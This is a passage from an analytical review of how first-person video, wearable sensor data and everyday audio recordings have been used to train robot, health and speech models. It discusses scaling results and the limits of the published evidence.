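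The human video also replaced some robot data. With new backgrounds, the faster version of the model did better with five demonstrations per task after 5,000 hours of human video than with 50 demonstrations and no human video. On physical robots, with a new tablecloth and different lighting, the model trained on 50,000 hours of human video succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time across four tasks, against 2.5 per cent for the model trained without it. Tasks with no demonstrations remain much harder. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data raised success on 20 such tasks from 20 to 30.5 per cent.

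DYNA-2's results on real robots cover the widest range of hours. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 14 tasks, with at most ten hours of robot data per task.

| First-person video | Average of 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap | Fetching a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% |
| 10,000 hours | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 hours | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% |
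| 1,000,000 hours | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% |

Success and prediction error diverged most clearly on the key-turning task. Prediction error fell gradually at every step, but no model trained on less than a million hours of video ever turned the key. A skill may need several small improvements before it works at all.

The task with the key also distorts the average. If every task counts equally, a rise of 90 points on that task adds more than six points to the average of all 14, which rose by only eight between 100,000 and a million hours. The average for the other 13 tasks rose from about 48 to about 50 per cent. DYNA-2's million-hour model was the best on only nine of the 14 tasks. The last 900,000 hours therefore gave the model one new skill but otherwise barely raised the average, whereas the step from 10,000 to 100,000 hours improved performance more broadly across the tasks.

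The company's publicity presents the results more favourably. In its corrected press release, Dyna Robotics (2026) said that success on high-precision manufacturing tasks had risen from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, a newsletter article, traces that figure to a single task. The release also gives 15 benchmark tasks and 13 minutes of robot data for the bottle cap, while the technical report gives 14 tasks and roughly ten minutes. Dyna ran the tests itself and has not released the model, the code or the video. Outsiders could still repeat part of the work, because 27 of the 39 tasks used to measure robot error come from a public dataset.

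Other companies have reached similar conclusions with less video. topicqueue reports that JoyAI-RA 0.5, a model from the Chinese retailer JD, kept improving on a real robot as JD increased its human video from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours. JD also used more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations. Ma and colleagues, at the Chinese company GigaAI and Tsinghua University, trained a model on 7,831 hours of first-person video, 346 hours of robot recordings and 77 hours of simulation. It completed 51.4 per cent of runs on Bench2Dex, a simulated test of many-fingered hands, compared with 45.6 per cent for the best earlier model and 27.2 per cent for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, or 29.7 per cent with touch sensors. On four real tasks, including dealing cards and picking up eggs, it succeeded 65 per cent of the time.

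GigaAI's model differs from its rivals in design as well as data, so its benchmark lead is weak evidence about the effect of human video alone. Much of the other evidence comes from a few groups. *HumanScale* and *Open-HumanWAM* share a lead researcher and a main data source. *EgoScale* and *DreamDojo* both come from Nvidia and give identical counts of scenes, tasks and objects, so their footage probably overlaps. Work by at least five groups now supports the main finding that more human video helps, but fewer groups have contributed evidence on exactly how the benefit changes with the amount of video.

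### More hours or more variety

*Open-HumanWAM* includes an experiment that separates the volume of data from its variety. The researchers took a 5,000-hour collection covering 2,288 tasks in 2,953 scenes and cut smaller sets from it in two ways. One series kept every task and scene but had fewer recordings of each. The other reduced variety along with hours, so its 100-hour set covered only 62 tasks in 222 scenes.

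Success rose by 4.7 more points per tenfold increase in hours in the series where the variety of backgrounds grew too. The researchers conclude that developers should expand both together. But both series end at the same 5,000 hours, so the one with the steeper line has to start lower. At 100 hours, video from thousands of places therefore produced higher success than video from a few hundred, by roughly eight points if the fitted lines meet at 5,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues cite similar earlier work on robot data, where extra demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping.

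*DreamDojo* also suggests that adding much more video may bring only small gains. The researchers pretrained on 55 hours from their own laboratory, then added the 829 hours from Apple headsets, then 43,827 hours of crowdsourced video. Across four tests of how closely the predicted video matched reality, the first 55 hours brought between 68 and 77 per cent of the total improvement, and the 43,827 hours brought between 4 and 17 per cent. The comparison put the largest set at a disadvantage, because the model drew equally from all three sources and trained for less time than the final version. Twelve volunteers compared the final version's larger model with the video generator it started from, and preferred the larger model's physics 73.5 per cent of the time.

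Variety is also the main advantage that customers' glasses would have over a paid workforce.

### From hands at work to a day in glasses

The makers of these datasets mostly asked or paid people to wear a camera while they worked with their hands. The largest exception is *Open-HumanWAM*, which took about 40,700 of its 50,000 hours from internet videos that people had chosen to film and publish. None of the results comes from people going about their lives in smart glasses. In *EgoScale*'s footage, shops and consumer goods account for 20.1 per cent of the hours, fashion for 11.8, repair services for 11.5, food and drink for another 11.5, and homes for 9.5 per cent.

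*Open-HumanWAM* also discarded just over half of its initial 104,000 hours of footage. It removed footage in which the hands were out of view or only partly visible, sequences where the tracking jumped, and any stretch in which the hands were active for less than 70 per cent of the time. Nearly all footage of people reading, talking, driving or watching television would fail these tests. Footage from glasses has a further problem, because the camera points where the face points and hands working at a low counter may fall below the frame. *Open-HumanWAM* also left walking out of the model's actions, because people's head and body movements are irregular and mostly irrelevant to the task.

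Seven million pairs of glasses, each recording for a minute a day, would produce 43 million hours of video a year. If one hour in fifty passed the same filter, as a guess for ordinary wear, 860,000 hours would remain, slightly less than DYNA-2 used. The usable share might be higher if wearers chose which minute to film, or lower if they mostly filmed their children and holidays. Either way, glasses would give robot developers about as much usable video as paid capture already provides, though from far more homes.

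The rejected footage might still be useful as unlabelled video, but the evidence conflicts. In *Open-HumanWAM*, a model trained only to predict 1,000 hours of video, without hand movements, succeeded 13 per cent of the time with new backgrounds, and further training did not help. A model given movement labels for half of the same footage reached 34.8 per cent at the same point in training and kept improving. Ma and colleagues also found that adding unlabelled video helped only a little. By contrast, when Dyna's researchers added 50,000 unlabelled hours to 50,000 labelled ones, the error on unfamiliar robots fell from 0.340 to 0.120.

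The most likely explanation is that Dyna's model already had plenty of labelled footage to learn how images and movements go together. The starting point was also poor, since the 1,000-hour model in Dyna's main series, which learned from video and movement together, had an error of 0.180 on unfamiliar robots. The benefit shrank with scale. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled hours reduced the error only from 0.10 to 0.084.

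The evidence that first-person video helps is even weaker for models that don't control robots. Models have long learned to recognise activities from collections such as EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D, which holds 3,670 hours of daily life from 931 camera wearers in nine countries. But the large experiments of 2026 measured whether a robot's arm ends up in the right place. None of them compared the answers of a general video-language model, the kind that answers questions about a film, when trained with and without first-person footage.

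First-person video might fill a gap in general models. On HandsOn, a simulated test of robot hands that Ma and colleagues also used, OpenAI's GPT-6 completed 5.2 per cent of the tasks when it directed the hand's position itself, compared with 30.6 per cent for GigaAI's specialised model. The comparison favoured the specialised model, because the benchmark supplies thousands of demonstrations for such models to learn from and tests control of a hand more than knowledge of the physical world. Dyna's experiment with unlabelled video is a more direct test of what a model learns about people by watching them. The extra 50,000 hours cut the error on robots by about two-thirds but did not improve the model's predictions of how human hands would move.

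## What has training on physiological signals achieved?

Robot developers have to pay for most of their first-person video, but watch makers already hold billions of hours of pulse, movement and sleep records, because customers wear the devices day and night and the devices upload their readings. It is less clear how much a model can learn from those records. The largest attempt so far is Google's SensorFM, from May 2026, which was trained on records from five million people.

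### From a day on the wrist to a prediction

SensorFM takes one day of data at a time, with 34 measurements for each of the day's 1,440 minutes. Before training, Narayanswamy and colleagues removed implausible readings, such as skin temperatures above 41°C, and data from when the watch was off the wrist. They then rescaled each measurement by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This gives step counts and skin temperatures equal weight in the error, and a model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1.

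SensorFM is trained by masked reconstruction, in which parts of the day's data are hidden and the model learns to restore them. Its encoder processes only the visible 20-minute pieces and turns each into 768 numbers. Its decoder takes those numbers, plus a blank marker for each hidden piece, and predicts the hidden values. After training, the decoder is useful only for filling gaps. All the health predictions use the encoder's output, called an embedding.

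Scattered gaps in sensor data are fairly easy to fill because the minutes on either side provide a lot of information. With nearly half of the measurements missing, SensorFM could still use the rest, and its error was 0.17. Long gaps in every measurement at once are much harder to fill, since the model has only the other hours and the usual daily rhythm to work from. When all measurements were missing for three hours, its error was 0.57, compared with 0.96 for drawing a straight line across the gap.

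Real records also have gaps. People take the watch off to charge it, older watches lack some sensors, and the watch measures blood oxygen only when the wearer is still. A developer could fill these gaps with estimates before training, but the model would then learn to reproduce the estimates. Google's method, developed for an earlier model called LSM-2, hides both real and artificial gaps from the encoder and scores the model only on the artificial ones. Because the number of gaps varies from day to day and chips work fastest on batches of equal size, the program drops the same number of pieces from every day and makes the encoder ignore any remaining gaps.

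Filling gaps in sensor data can help a fitness app correct its step counts. When the researchers deleted an hour from each test day, the average step count fell from 6,227 to 5,959, and filling the gap with SensorFM raised it to 6,208. They report this as 99.7 per cent accuracy, but leaving the gap empty gives 95.7 per cent on the same measure.

To predict a diagnosis, the researchers leave SensorFM unchanged and fit a small formula to its output. They average each of the 768 numbers over all of a person's days and also record how much it varies, which makes 1,536 numbers per person. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then condenses these to the 50 combinations that differ most between people. The estimated probability that someone has, say, diabetes is

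$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_{50} z_{50})}}$$

where $z_1$ to $z_{50}$ are the person's 50 numbers, and $b$ and the weights $w$ come from people whose diagnosis the researchers know. The formula is deliberately small. For many conditions they had only a few hundred or a few thousand such people, and 1,536 weights could easily have fitted the quirks of that group. They fitted each formula on four-fifths of the people, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group.

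### One trillion minutes

Narayanswamy and colleagues describe their training data as more than one trillion minutes. Ten weeks from each of five million people is 350 million days, or 504 billion minutes, which is only about half that total even with no data missing. After the researchers removed days with more than 80 per cent of their data missing, about 175 million day-long samples remained, or about 252 billion minutes.

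The researchers probably count each sensor separately, though they don't say so. The watches have five relevant sensors, and 175 million days of 1,440 minutes, multiplied by five, comes to 1.26 trillion. The researchers also give a total of "over 2 billion hours", or 120 billion minutes, which may leave out the gaps within each day. Their claim to have fifty times as much data as the largest earlier project, by Apple, works only with this smaller figure, so it is the fairer one to compare with other datasets. It amounts to about 400 hours per person.

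### More people or a bigger model

The researchers trained models of four sizes, from about 140,000 to 111 million parameters, on data from 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million people. The table shows the error in restoring hidden data, so lower is better.

| People in the training data | 0.14 million parameters | 0.9 million | 7 million | 111 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.428 | 0.364 | 0.402 | 1.082 |
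| 50,000 | 0.415 | 0.351 | 0.319 | 0.466 |
| 500,000 | 0.419 | 0.349 | 0.307 | 0.299 |
| 5 million | 0.414 | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.285 |

Narayanswamy and colleagues highlight a 31 per cent fall in error, from 0.414 to 0.285, between two models that were both trained on data from all five million people. The fall therefore shows the value of a bigger model. Data from more people helped much less. The two smallest models gained nothing beyond 50,000 people, and the 7-million-parameter model gained almost nothing beyond 500,000. For the largest model, going from 500,000 people to 5 million cut the error by about 5 per cent.

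The effect on health predictions was smaller still. The usual score for a yes-or-no prediction is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. With training data from ten times as many people, the largest model's average AUC rose from 0.746 to 0.752. For predictions of a quantity, such as blood sugar, the average correlation with the true value rose from 0.608 to 0.612.

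Google's team emphasises that the average AUC rose from 0.664 to 0.681, 0.710 and 0.752 as the data and model grew together, and concludes that the method has yet to reach its limit. But in the last step, the bigger model added 0.036 and data from another 4.5 million people added 0.006. An even bigger model might make better use of the extra data, because the two larger models kept improving with more people after the two smallest had stopped. The researchers did not report results for a bigger model, though the largest SensorFM is thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

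### Against age, sex and weight

The team tested SensorFM on 35 tasks, using data from 13,985 Fitbit wearers in three American studies of metabolism, sleep and mental health. Doctors can guess a good deal about someone's health without a watch, so the team compared SensorFM with a predictor that used only the person's age, sex, race and body-mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). A second predictor used 680 conventional summaries of the same sensor data, such as average heart rate and the regularity of the daily rhythm. These are the AUCs for nine of the tasks.

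| Prediction | Age, sex, race and BMI | Conventional summaries | SensorFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Smoker | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Depression, by questionnaire | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| High blood pressure diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Cardiovascular diagnosis | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
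| Pre-diabetes, by blood test | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| High blood lipids, by blood test | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

SensorFM beat the conventional summaries on 34 of the 35 tasks, which is good evidence that pretraining finds patterns that experts had not thought to measure. The comparison with age, sex, race and BMI makes sense for 31 of the tasks, since the other four are to predict age, height, weight and BMI. SensorFM won 24 of them. (The researchers write "24 of 30", but their table lists 31.)

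The biggest gains were in predicting things that affect a person's daily routine or pulse, such as having a job or smoking. The watch data added little or nothing for the diseases that doctors would most like to catch. Only about 35 of the 1,524 people in the cardiovascular test had a diagnosis, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.71 is not meaningful. SensorFM also did worse than the simpler predictor on three scores of future heart disease risk, but the formulas for those scores include age and sex, which gave that predictor an advantage.

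For depression, an AUC of 0.73 means the model ranks a depressed person above a non-depressed one 73 times in 100, compared with 65 for a predictor that uses no watch data. That might help to decide whom to screen, but it is far too weak for a diagnosis. The tests compare different people, and Narayanswamy and colleagues caution that detecting a change in one person's health over time is a different problem, although it is the one most watch owners would care about.

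Searching for a better final formula helps a little. The team had AI agents based on Google's Gemini write and test more than 30,000 alternatives, and the best ones beat the simple formula on most tasks. Most of the best ones were still weighted sums of 50 to 100 numbers, which suggests that the shortage of people with known diagnoses limits the results more than the choice of formula.

### The models that led to SensorFM

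According to *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues, 2026), Apple's researchers were the first to train foundation models on a large collection of pulse and heart-rhythm recordings from wearables. They trained their 2024 pulse model on about 300,000 hours of recordings from 141,000 people, roughly two hours each. Google followed that year with its Large Sensor Model (LSM), trained on minute-by-minute summaries of 40 million hours of data from 165,000 people. LSM provided the first evidence that wearable models follow scaling laws. LSM-2 then introduced a method for learning from incomplete records.

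Apple instead trained its next model, described in *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), on 27 quantities that the Apple Watch and iPhone calculate, such as walking speed, flights of stairs climbed and resting heart rate. The model received hourly averages of these quantities, one week at a time. The data covered 2.5 billion hours from 162,000 people, but contained about 15 billion of the 69 billion possible hourly values.

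Those gaps were one reason why Apple rejected masked reconstruction. A model that has to restore everything pays most attention to whatever appears most often, while some of the most informative measurements are rare. An example is VO2max, an estimate of how much oxygen the body can use in hard exercise, which the watch works out only from outdoor workouts. Masked reconstruction also did badly in Apple's early experiments. The researchers used contrastive learning instead, in which the model learns to tell whether two weeks of data come from the same person. In its basic form, the error for person $i$ is

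$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j')/\tau)}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the embeddings of two of that person's weeks, the $z_j'$ in the sum are the second weeks of everyone in the batch, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two embeddings are, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the model must tell people apart. The error falls as a person's two weeks come to look more like each other than like anyone else's. Apple's model did well on 57 health-related tasks, especially those tied to behaviour, such as predicting sleep. Most results improved further when the researchers combined it with the earlier pulse model.

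*SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025), another Google project, trained a model to connect sensor data with language. The researchers had 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people but no descriptions of it, so they generated captions automatically. The captions gave averages and extremes, described trends and spikes, or reported the wearer's activities, such as an outdoor bike ride from minute 550 to minute 561. The model learned to match each day of data with its caption and to write captions itself. It recognised activities better when trained on more data, but for some model sizes the gains shrank beyond 12 million hours. SensorFM's smaller versions levelled off in much the same way.

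The largest open study covers only movement. For *Inertia-1*, Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026) gathered 18.2 million hours of motion recordings from more than 115,000 people, mostly from UK Biobank, a British research cohort, and the American health survey NHANES. They trained over 1,000 models to compare methods under the same conditions. The best of eight pretrained models beat the better of two trained from scratch by 0.04 AUC at recognising activities, 0.16 at detecting the sudden freezing that interrupts walking in Parkinson's disease, and 0.20 at predicting disease. This comparison somewhat favours pretraining because it picks the best from a larger group.

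No training method performed best on every task. A contrastive method scored 0.79 for diabetes but 0.51, barely above guessing, for Parkinson's disease. A masked-reconstruction method scored 0.54 for diabetes and 0.73 for Parkinson's. Apple and Google may therefore both have chosen sensible methods for their own data.

Xu and colleagues also found that enlarging the model from 10 million to 100 million parameters brought almost no improvement, while adding more people did help. This is compatible with Google's apparently opposite result, because the experiment on model size used the American survey, which has 14,000 participants. SensorFM's largest version also did worse than a smaller one when it had data from only 5,000 or 50,000 people. Large models need more data than such collections provide, and small models soon stop improving as data is added.

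| Model | People | Hours of data | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's pulse model (2024) | 141,000 | 300,000 | Raw pulse signal |
| LSM (2024) | 165,000 | 40 million | Summaries by the minute |
| SensorLM (2025) | 103,000 | 60 million | Summaries by the minute |
| Apple's behaviour model (2025) | 162,000 | 2.5 billion | Summaries by the hour |
| Inertia-1 (2026) | 115,000 | 18 million | Movement readings |
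| SensorFM (2026) | 5 million | 2 billion | Summaries by the minute |

### One maker's watches

All of SensorFM's data comes from Fitbit and Pixel Watch devices. The hardware varies somewhat because it includes devices released between 2012 and 2024, but Google calculates the 34 measurements its own way, and other makers may calculate them differently. Narayanswamy and colleagues expect that SensorFM would need adapting to work with other brands.

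In *Wearable AI in the Era of Large Sensor Models* (April 2026), Cai, Guo and colleagues argue that most evidence for scaling in this field comes from uniform hardware worn on the same part of the body. A ring, a watch and a chest strap record the same heartbeat differently, and a loose strap or a different wrist also changes the signal. The researchers worry that these differences could grow with scale instead of averaging out, so that pooling several companies' records would help less than the total number of hours suggests.

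The evidence that models can carry over to new hardware is limited but fairly encouraging. Xu and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on wrist movement also improved results for sensors worn elsewhere on the body and for other kinds of motion sensor. Mixing British and American recordings in pretraining helped too. Alchieri and colleagues trained their skin-conductance model on recordings from a single type of wristband, and it still worked on two devices not used in training. These tests do not show that performance keeps rising predictably as mixed data accumulates, which is what Cai and colleagues ask for.

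Averaging by the minute loses information that may matter for health. SensorFM's input doesn't capture individual heartbeats or movements lasting less than a second. Xu and colleagues found that one movement reading per second was nearly enough to recognise activities, but that predicting disease clearly benefited from more frequent readings.

The labels are another weakness. Of the 35 tasks, 21 use labels that participants reported themselves, eight use screening questionnaires and only six use laboratory tests. People may not know they have high blood pressure, and turning a questionnaire score into a yes or no puts people with nearly identical answers in different groups. The participants are also not typical of the population. Women make up 59 per cent of the pretraining participants, and 79 per cent of those in the health studies are white.

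Researchers outside the large companies can hardly check any of this at scale. Alchieri and colleagues combined 29 public datasets of skin conductance, totalling about 23,000 hours from 731 people. Their model improved as they added data, but its accuracy at tasks such as detecting stress rarely exceeded 70 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question.

### Health models and general-purpose models

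Every result so far concerns health or physical activity. None of these projects trained a general model, like those behind chatbots, on sensor data to see whether it improved at other tasks.

General models have done badly when given raw sensor readings. Zhang and colleagues gave a day of readings to Gemini 2.0 and to Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google, and asked which of 20 activities the person had done. Both scored about 0.5, the same as guessing, while SensorLM scored 0.84. Newer models may do better, but a day of minute-by-minute readings written out as text takes more than 200,000 tokens. SensorLM also depended heavily on its captions. When the researchers left out those describing activities and moods, it did no better than guessing, so sensor data without activity and mood records would have taught the model little about language.

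Cai and colleagues describe several ways to combine sensor models with language models. A developer can write the readings as text, convert them into special tokens, train a sensor model whose embeddings match those of words, or let a language model call a sensor model as a tool. Google used the last approach when it passed SensorFM's predictions to Gemini as text, so Gemini did not need to be trained on the wearable data.

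The recordings also contain less data than their length suggests. SensorFM's 175 million days of recordings come to about 430 billion of the 20-minute pieces it reads, or 3 per cent of the number of tokens in Llama 3's training text. Many of those pieces are predictable, because most people sleep at night and sit for much of the day. A single pattern accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in SensorFM's embeddings, and 150 to 200 numbers capture nearly all of it.

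Models trained on general data can also work on bodily signals. Alchieri and colleagues found that general time-series models, which learn from sequences of measurements in many fields, were about as accurate as their own model trained on skin conductance. The specialised model needed at most a twentieth of the computing, which is an advantage on devices with small batteries.

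## What could continuous audio of everyday life teach a model?

Speech is much closer than pulse readings to what language models already learn from, because software can turn it into text. What a model could learn from a microphone worn all day depends first on the form in which it receives the speech.

### Transcripts and audio tokens

The simplest method is to transcribe the recording with speech-recognition software and train on the text, as with web pages. A transcript leaves out tone, emphasis, hesitation and most of the timing, and it adds the software's mistakes.

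The other method turns the sound into audio tokens, which are codes from a fixed list that stand for short slices of sound, and trains the model to predict the next code. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds. Semantic tokens preserve what someone said but lose the speaker's identity and intonation. Codec tokens come from compression software designed to reproduce the sound, so a model trained on them learns acoustic detail before meaning. Fused tokens represent each slice with several codes, the first of which is reserved for meaning.

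| Form | Items per second of speech | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, at 150 words a minute | about 3 | Tone, timing, overlap |
| Semantic tokens | 25 to 50 | Speaker's identity, intonation |
| Codec tokens | about 600 | Clear link to meaning |
| Fused tokens (Mimi, a common type) | 100 | Some meaning, compared with semantic tokens |

Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026), in *GSLM2*, a paper mostly from Meta, measured how much harder it is to learn language from speech than from text. They trained speech-only models on up to 6 million hours of English conversation from the internet, and text models on automatic transcripts of the same recordings. They then tested whether each model preferred a real word to an invented one, a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and a story's true ending to the ending of another story. With an earlier kind of audio token, a speech-only model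 would have needed roughly 10,000 times more data to match the text model. Their new design, which reads six streams of tokens at once, cut that to about 100 times, though it does not explicitly preserve intonation.

A developer who mainly wants the words is therefore better off with transcripts, but these contain relatively little text. Six million hours of non-stop talk would yield under 70 billion text tokens, less than 0.5% of Llama 3's training text. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026) adds that speech has no equivalent of Wikipedia, a large body of carefully edited, information-rich material.

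Audio tokens are worth the extra computing when the model has to listen and speak. Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a model that started from a text model and trained on more than 100 million hours of podcasts, audiobooks, broadcasts and interviews. Given a few examples, it could do tasks it had never trained on, such as converting one voice into another or editing speech. Its general knowledge probably came mostly from the text model. *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models* (2025) found that models that start from a text model and train on a mixture of speech and text improve faster with added computing than speech-only models do.

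### What podcasts leave out

Developers already have plenty of recorded talk, so everyday recordings would have to supply something that podcasts lack. Podcasts already contain a lot of interruptions and overlapping speech. In *DuplexChat*, Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) collected 415,000 hours of two-person podcast dialogue in English and Japanese. In a sample of the English dialogues, the speaker changed about six times a minute, and 48 per cent of the changes involved overlapping speech. Listeners also made short signals such as "mm-hm", called backchannels, about three times a minute.

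The researchers discarded any stretch with a third voice and any in which one person did more than 80 per cent of the talking. Those rules would exclude much of the talk at a family dinner. Lu and colleagues found that public training data contains little speech from third parties and almost no sustained simultaneous talk, and that no system they reviewed could reliably keep talking while the other person was also talking. Developers cannot easily synthesise this kind of speech either, because nobody has worked out how to generate two people talking sensibly at once.

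Continuous audio would also capture speech at home or at work that, unlike a podcast, isn't meant for an audience. A plumber might tell an apprentice, "Turn it a bit further and stop when it grips." Few people write such advice down, and it makes little sense without a view of the pipe, so recordings from camera glasses would be more useful than those from an audio-only pendant.

Private knowledge is also rare in public text, but it may be useful mainly to the person it concerns. In *Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 14 adults spent seven to ten days wearing a smartwatch that recorded whenever it detected speech. Without any training on the recordings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the transcripts and listed each person's habits, such as deflecting when an authority figure challenges them. It then used the list to predict what the person would do next in a conversation.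 Another AI model scored the predictions from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.60 when Gemini had the person's own habits, and 0.46 when it had either no history or a different participant's habits.

### Is two-way conversation the scarce ingredient?

A full-duplex model can listen while it speaks, so a user can interrupt it. Recordings that put each speaker on a separate track with exact timing help a model learn this. Lu and colleagues count only about 5,000 public hours of suitable conversation, most of it English telephone calls. Collecting more requires two willing people, two-channel equipment, careful time-stamping and privacy checks. The figures below for individual systems come from Lu and colleagues, the MiMo-Audio paper, and *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026).

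| Model | Hours | Source of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | 2,000 | Telephone calls |
| Moshi | 7 million | Transcribed recordings |
| | 2,000 | Telephone calls |
| | over 20,000 | Synthetic dialogue |
| SyncLLM | 212,000 | Synthetic dialogue |
| | 2,000 | Real dialogue |
| MinMo (turn-taking component) | 3,000 | Real dialogue |
| | 1,000 | Simulated dialogue |
| MiMo-Audio | over 100 million | Podcasts, audiobooks, broadcasts, interviews |

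Lu and colleagues argue that the shortage of natural two-way conversation is what limits these systems. Models with similar designs handle different kinds of interruption, and the differences follow their training data more closely than their architecture. Moshi's developers say it learned turn-taking during the training stage that used the telephone calls. This evidence is only suggestive, because the developers did not report training a version without the calls for comparison.

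Chen and colleagues found evidence that the shortage is not decisive. They took Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that already understood speech but could converse only in strict turns, and left its parameters unchanged. They added small trainable parts to control when it speaks, pauses and yields, and trained them on no more than a few tens of thousands of dialogues in any run. The whole process took about 30 hours on one AI chip. Among the open systems they tested, theirs was the least likely to cut in when the user merely paused. Qwen3-Omni had already learned from a great deal of speech, so the result shows that a model may need little extra data to learn conversational timing once it understands speech.

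Software can also separate a recording of mixed voices into two tracks, one for each speaker. Nakata, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *DialogueSidon*, trained a model on about 2,200 hours of telephone calls to separate voices and clean up the sound, and used it to produce the tracks in DuplexChat. The English part of DuplexChat used about 2 per cent of the available podcast feeds. At the same yield, the remaining feeds would bring the total to about 14 million hours. The researchers have not yet tested whether training on the separated tracks makes a better dialogue model.

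A pendant records everyone in the room together, as a podcast does, so wearables would not automatically provide a separate track for each speaker. Glasses with a contact microphone, such as Aria Gen 2, can isolate the wearer's voice, so a conversation between two people wearing them would produce the separate tracks that researchers want.

### Sixty-one hours from one child

The best evidence on learning from recordings of a single life comes from *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The study used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The footage covered about 1 per cent of his waking life and contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances transcribed by people.

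The model learned by the contrastive method that Apple used on weeks of watch data, but here it had to match each frame with the utterance from the same moment, without any object labels.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures and checking whether it chose the matching picture. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | 22 common words, pictures from the child's video | 64 words, pictures of objects on white backgrounds |
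|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's recordings | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP, trained on 400 million web images with captions | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version shows that the model learned from words and objects occurring together. The first column makes 61 hours of the child's recordings look nearly as good as 400 million captioned images, but both models had trouble with vague categories such as "hand" and "floor". On clear pictures of objects, the model trained on the child's recordings was far behind the other.

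The model in the study was trained on transcripts, which leave out intonation, and on still frames, which make verbs hard to learn. Training repeated the same material many times. Vong and colleagues also point out that the model only received the results of the child's choices about where to look and what to play with.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, addressed some of these limits by transcribing about 500 hours of video from three children with OpenAI's Whisper software. Whisper often confused speakers and sometimes invented repeated phrases, which the researchers filtered out. Training on its transcripts of the first child's original videos gave a score of 56.9 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent in the earlier study, although the researchers had also changed the part of the model that processes pictures. Adding the rest of that child's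 recordings, for about 3.5 times the original amount of data, raised the score only to 63.2 per cent. One likely reason is that the new videos showed much the same home and kinds of conversation.

On a harder test with 41 words, models trained separately on each of the three children's recordings scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest score came from the recordings of a child whose parents had often discussed things unrelated to what the camera showed while the child was present. This would be a common problem with glasses, since adults often talk about absent people and past events. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, try to reduce it by tracking objects through the frames around each utterance, so that a word can be matched to something that appeared a moment earlier or later. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*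 (2026) trained a model on the video once, in chronological order, and the model still learned which words go with which objects.

### Recorders worn all day

Researchers who study how children learn to talk have used day-long audio recorders for years, so their collections are the closest existing match to always-on audio as training data. For *BabyHuBERT*, Charlot, Kunze and colleagues (2025) gathered 39,029 hours of audio from recorders worn by children in 11 countries, covering more than 40 languages. They estimate that about 80 per cent of such audio is silence or noise, but speech-detection software kept 13,164 hours, a third of the total. Either these recordings contained more talk than usual or the software kept some noise.

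The researchers pretrained a model on these hours by hiding parts of the sound, then fine-tuned it to mark when the child wearing the recorder, another child, a man or a woman was speaking. It scored 64 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed speech and false alarms. A model pretrained on adult audiobooks scored 51 after the same fine-tuning, but it had only 960 hours of pretraining, so the gap may reflect the amount of audio as well as the kind. A model pretrained on 4,300 hours of day-long American recordings scored 58.

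This is good evidence that training on messy recordings helps a model process other messy recordings. The task is hard even for people. Two listeners who marked the same audio had an agreement score of only 69.8, and the best version of BabyHuBERT reached 66.9. *BabAR* (2026) reports that BabyHuBERT and the 4,300-hour model are the only two models of their kind trained on children's day-long recordings. Both learned to represent speech sounds, and neither is a language model that could answer questions.

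Adults' wearables have similar problems with distance and silence. *MUSCAT* (2026) compared speech-recognition errors across recording devices. When the speaker wore Meta's Aria glasses, the software made up to 29 per cent fewer errors than with a separate recorder. When someone else wore them, it got 9.7 per cent of English words wrong, compared with 8.2 per cent for the recorder. Speech recognition from a wearable therefore works best for the wearer, although much of any conversation comes from other people.

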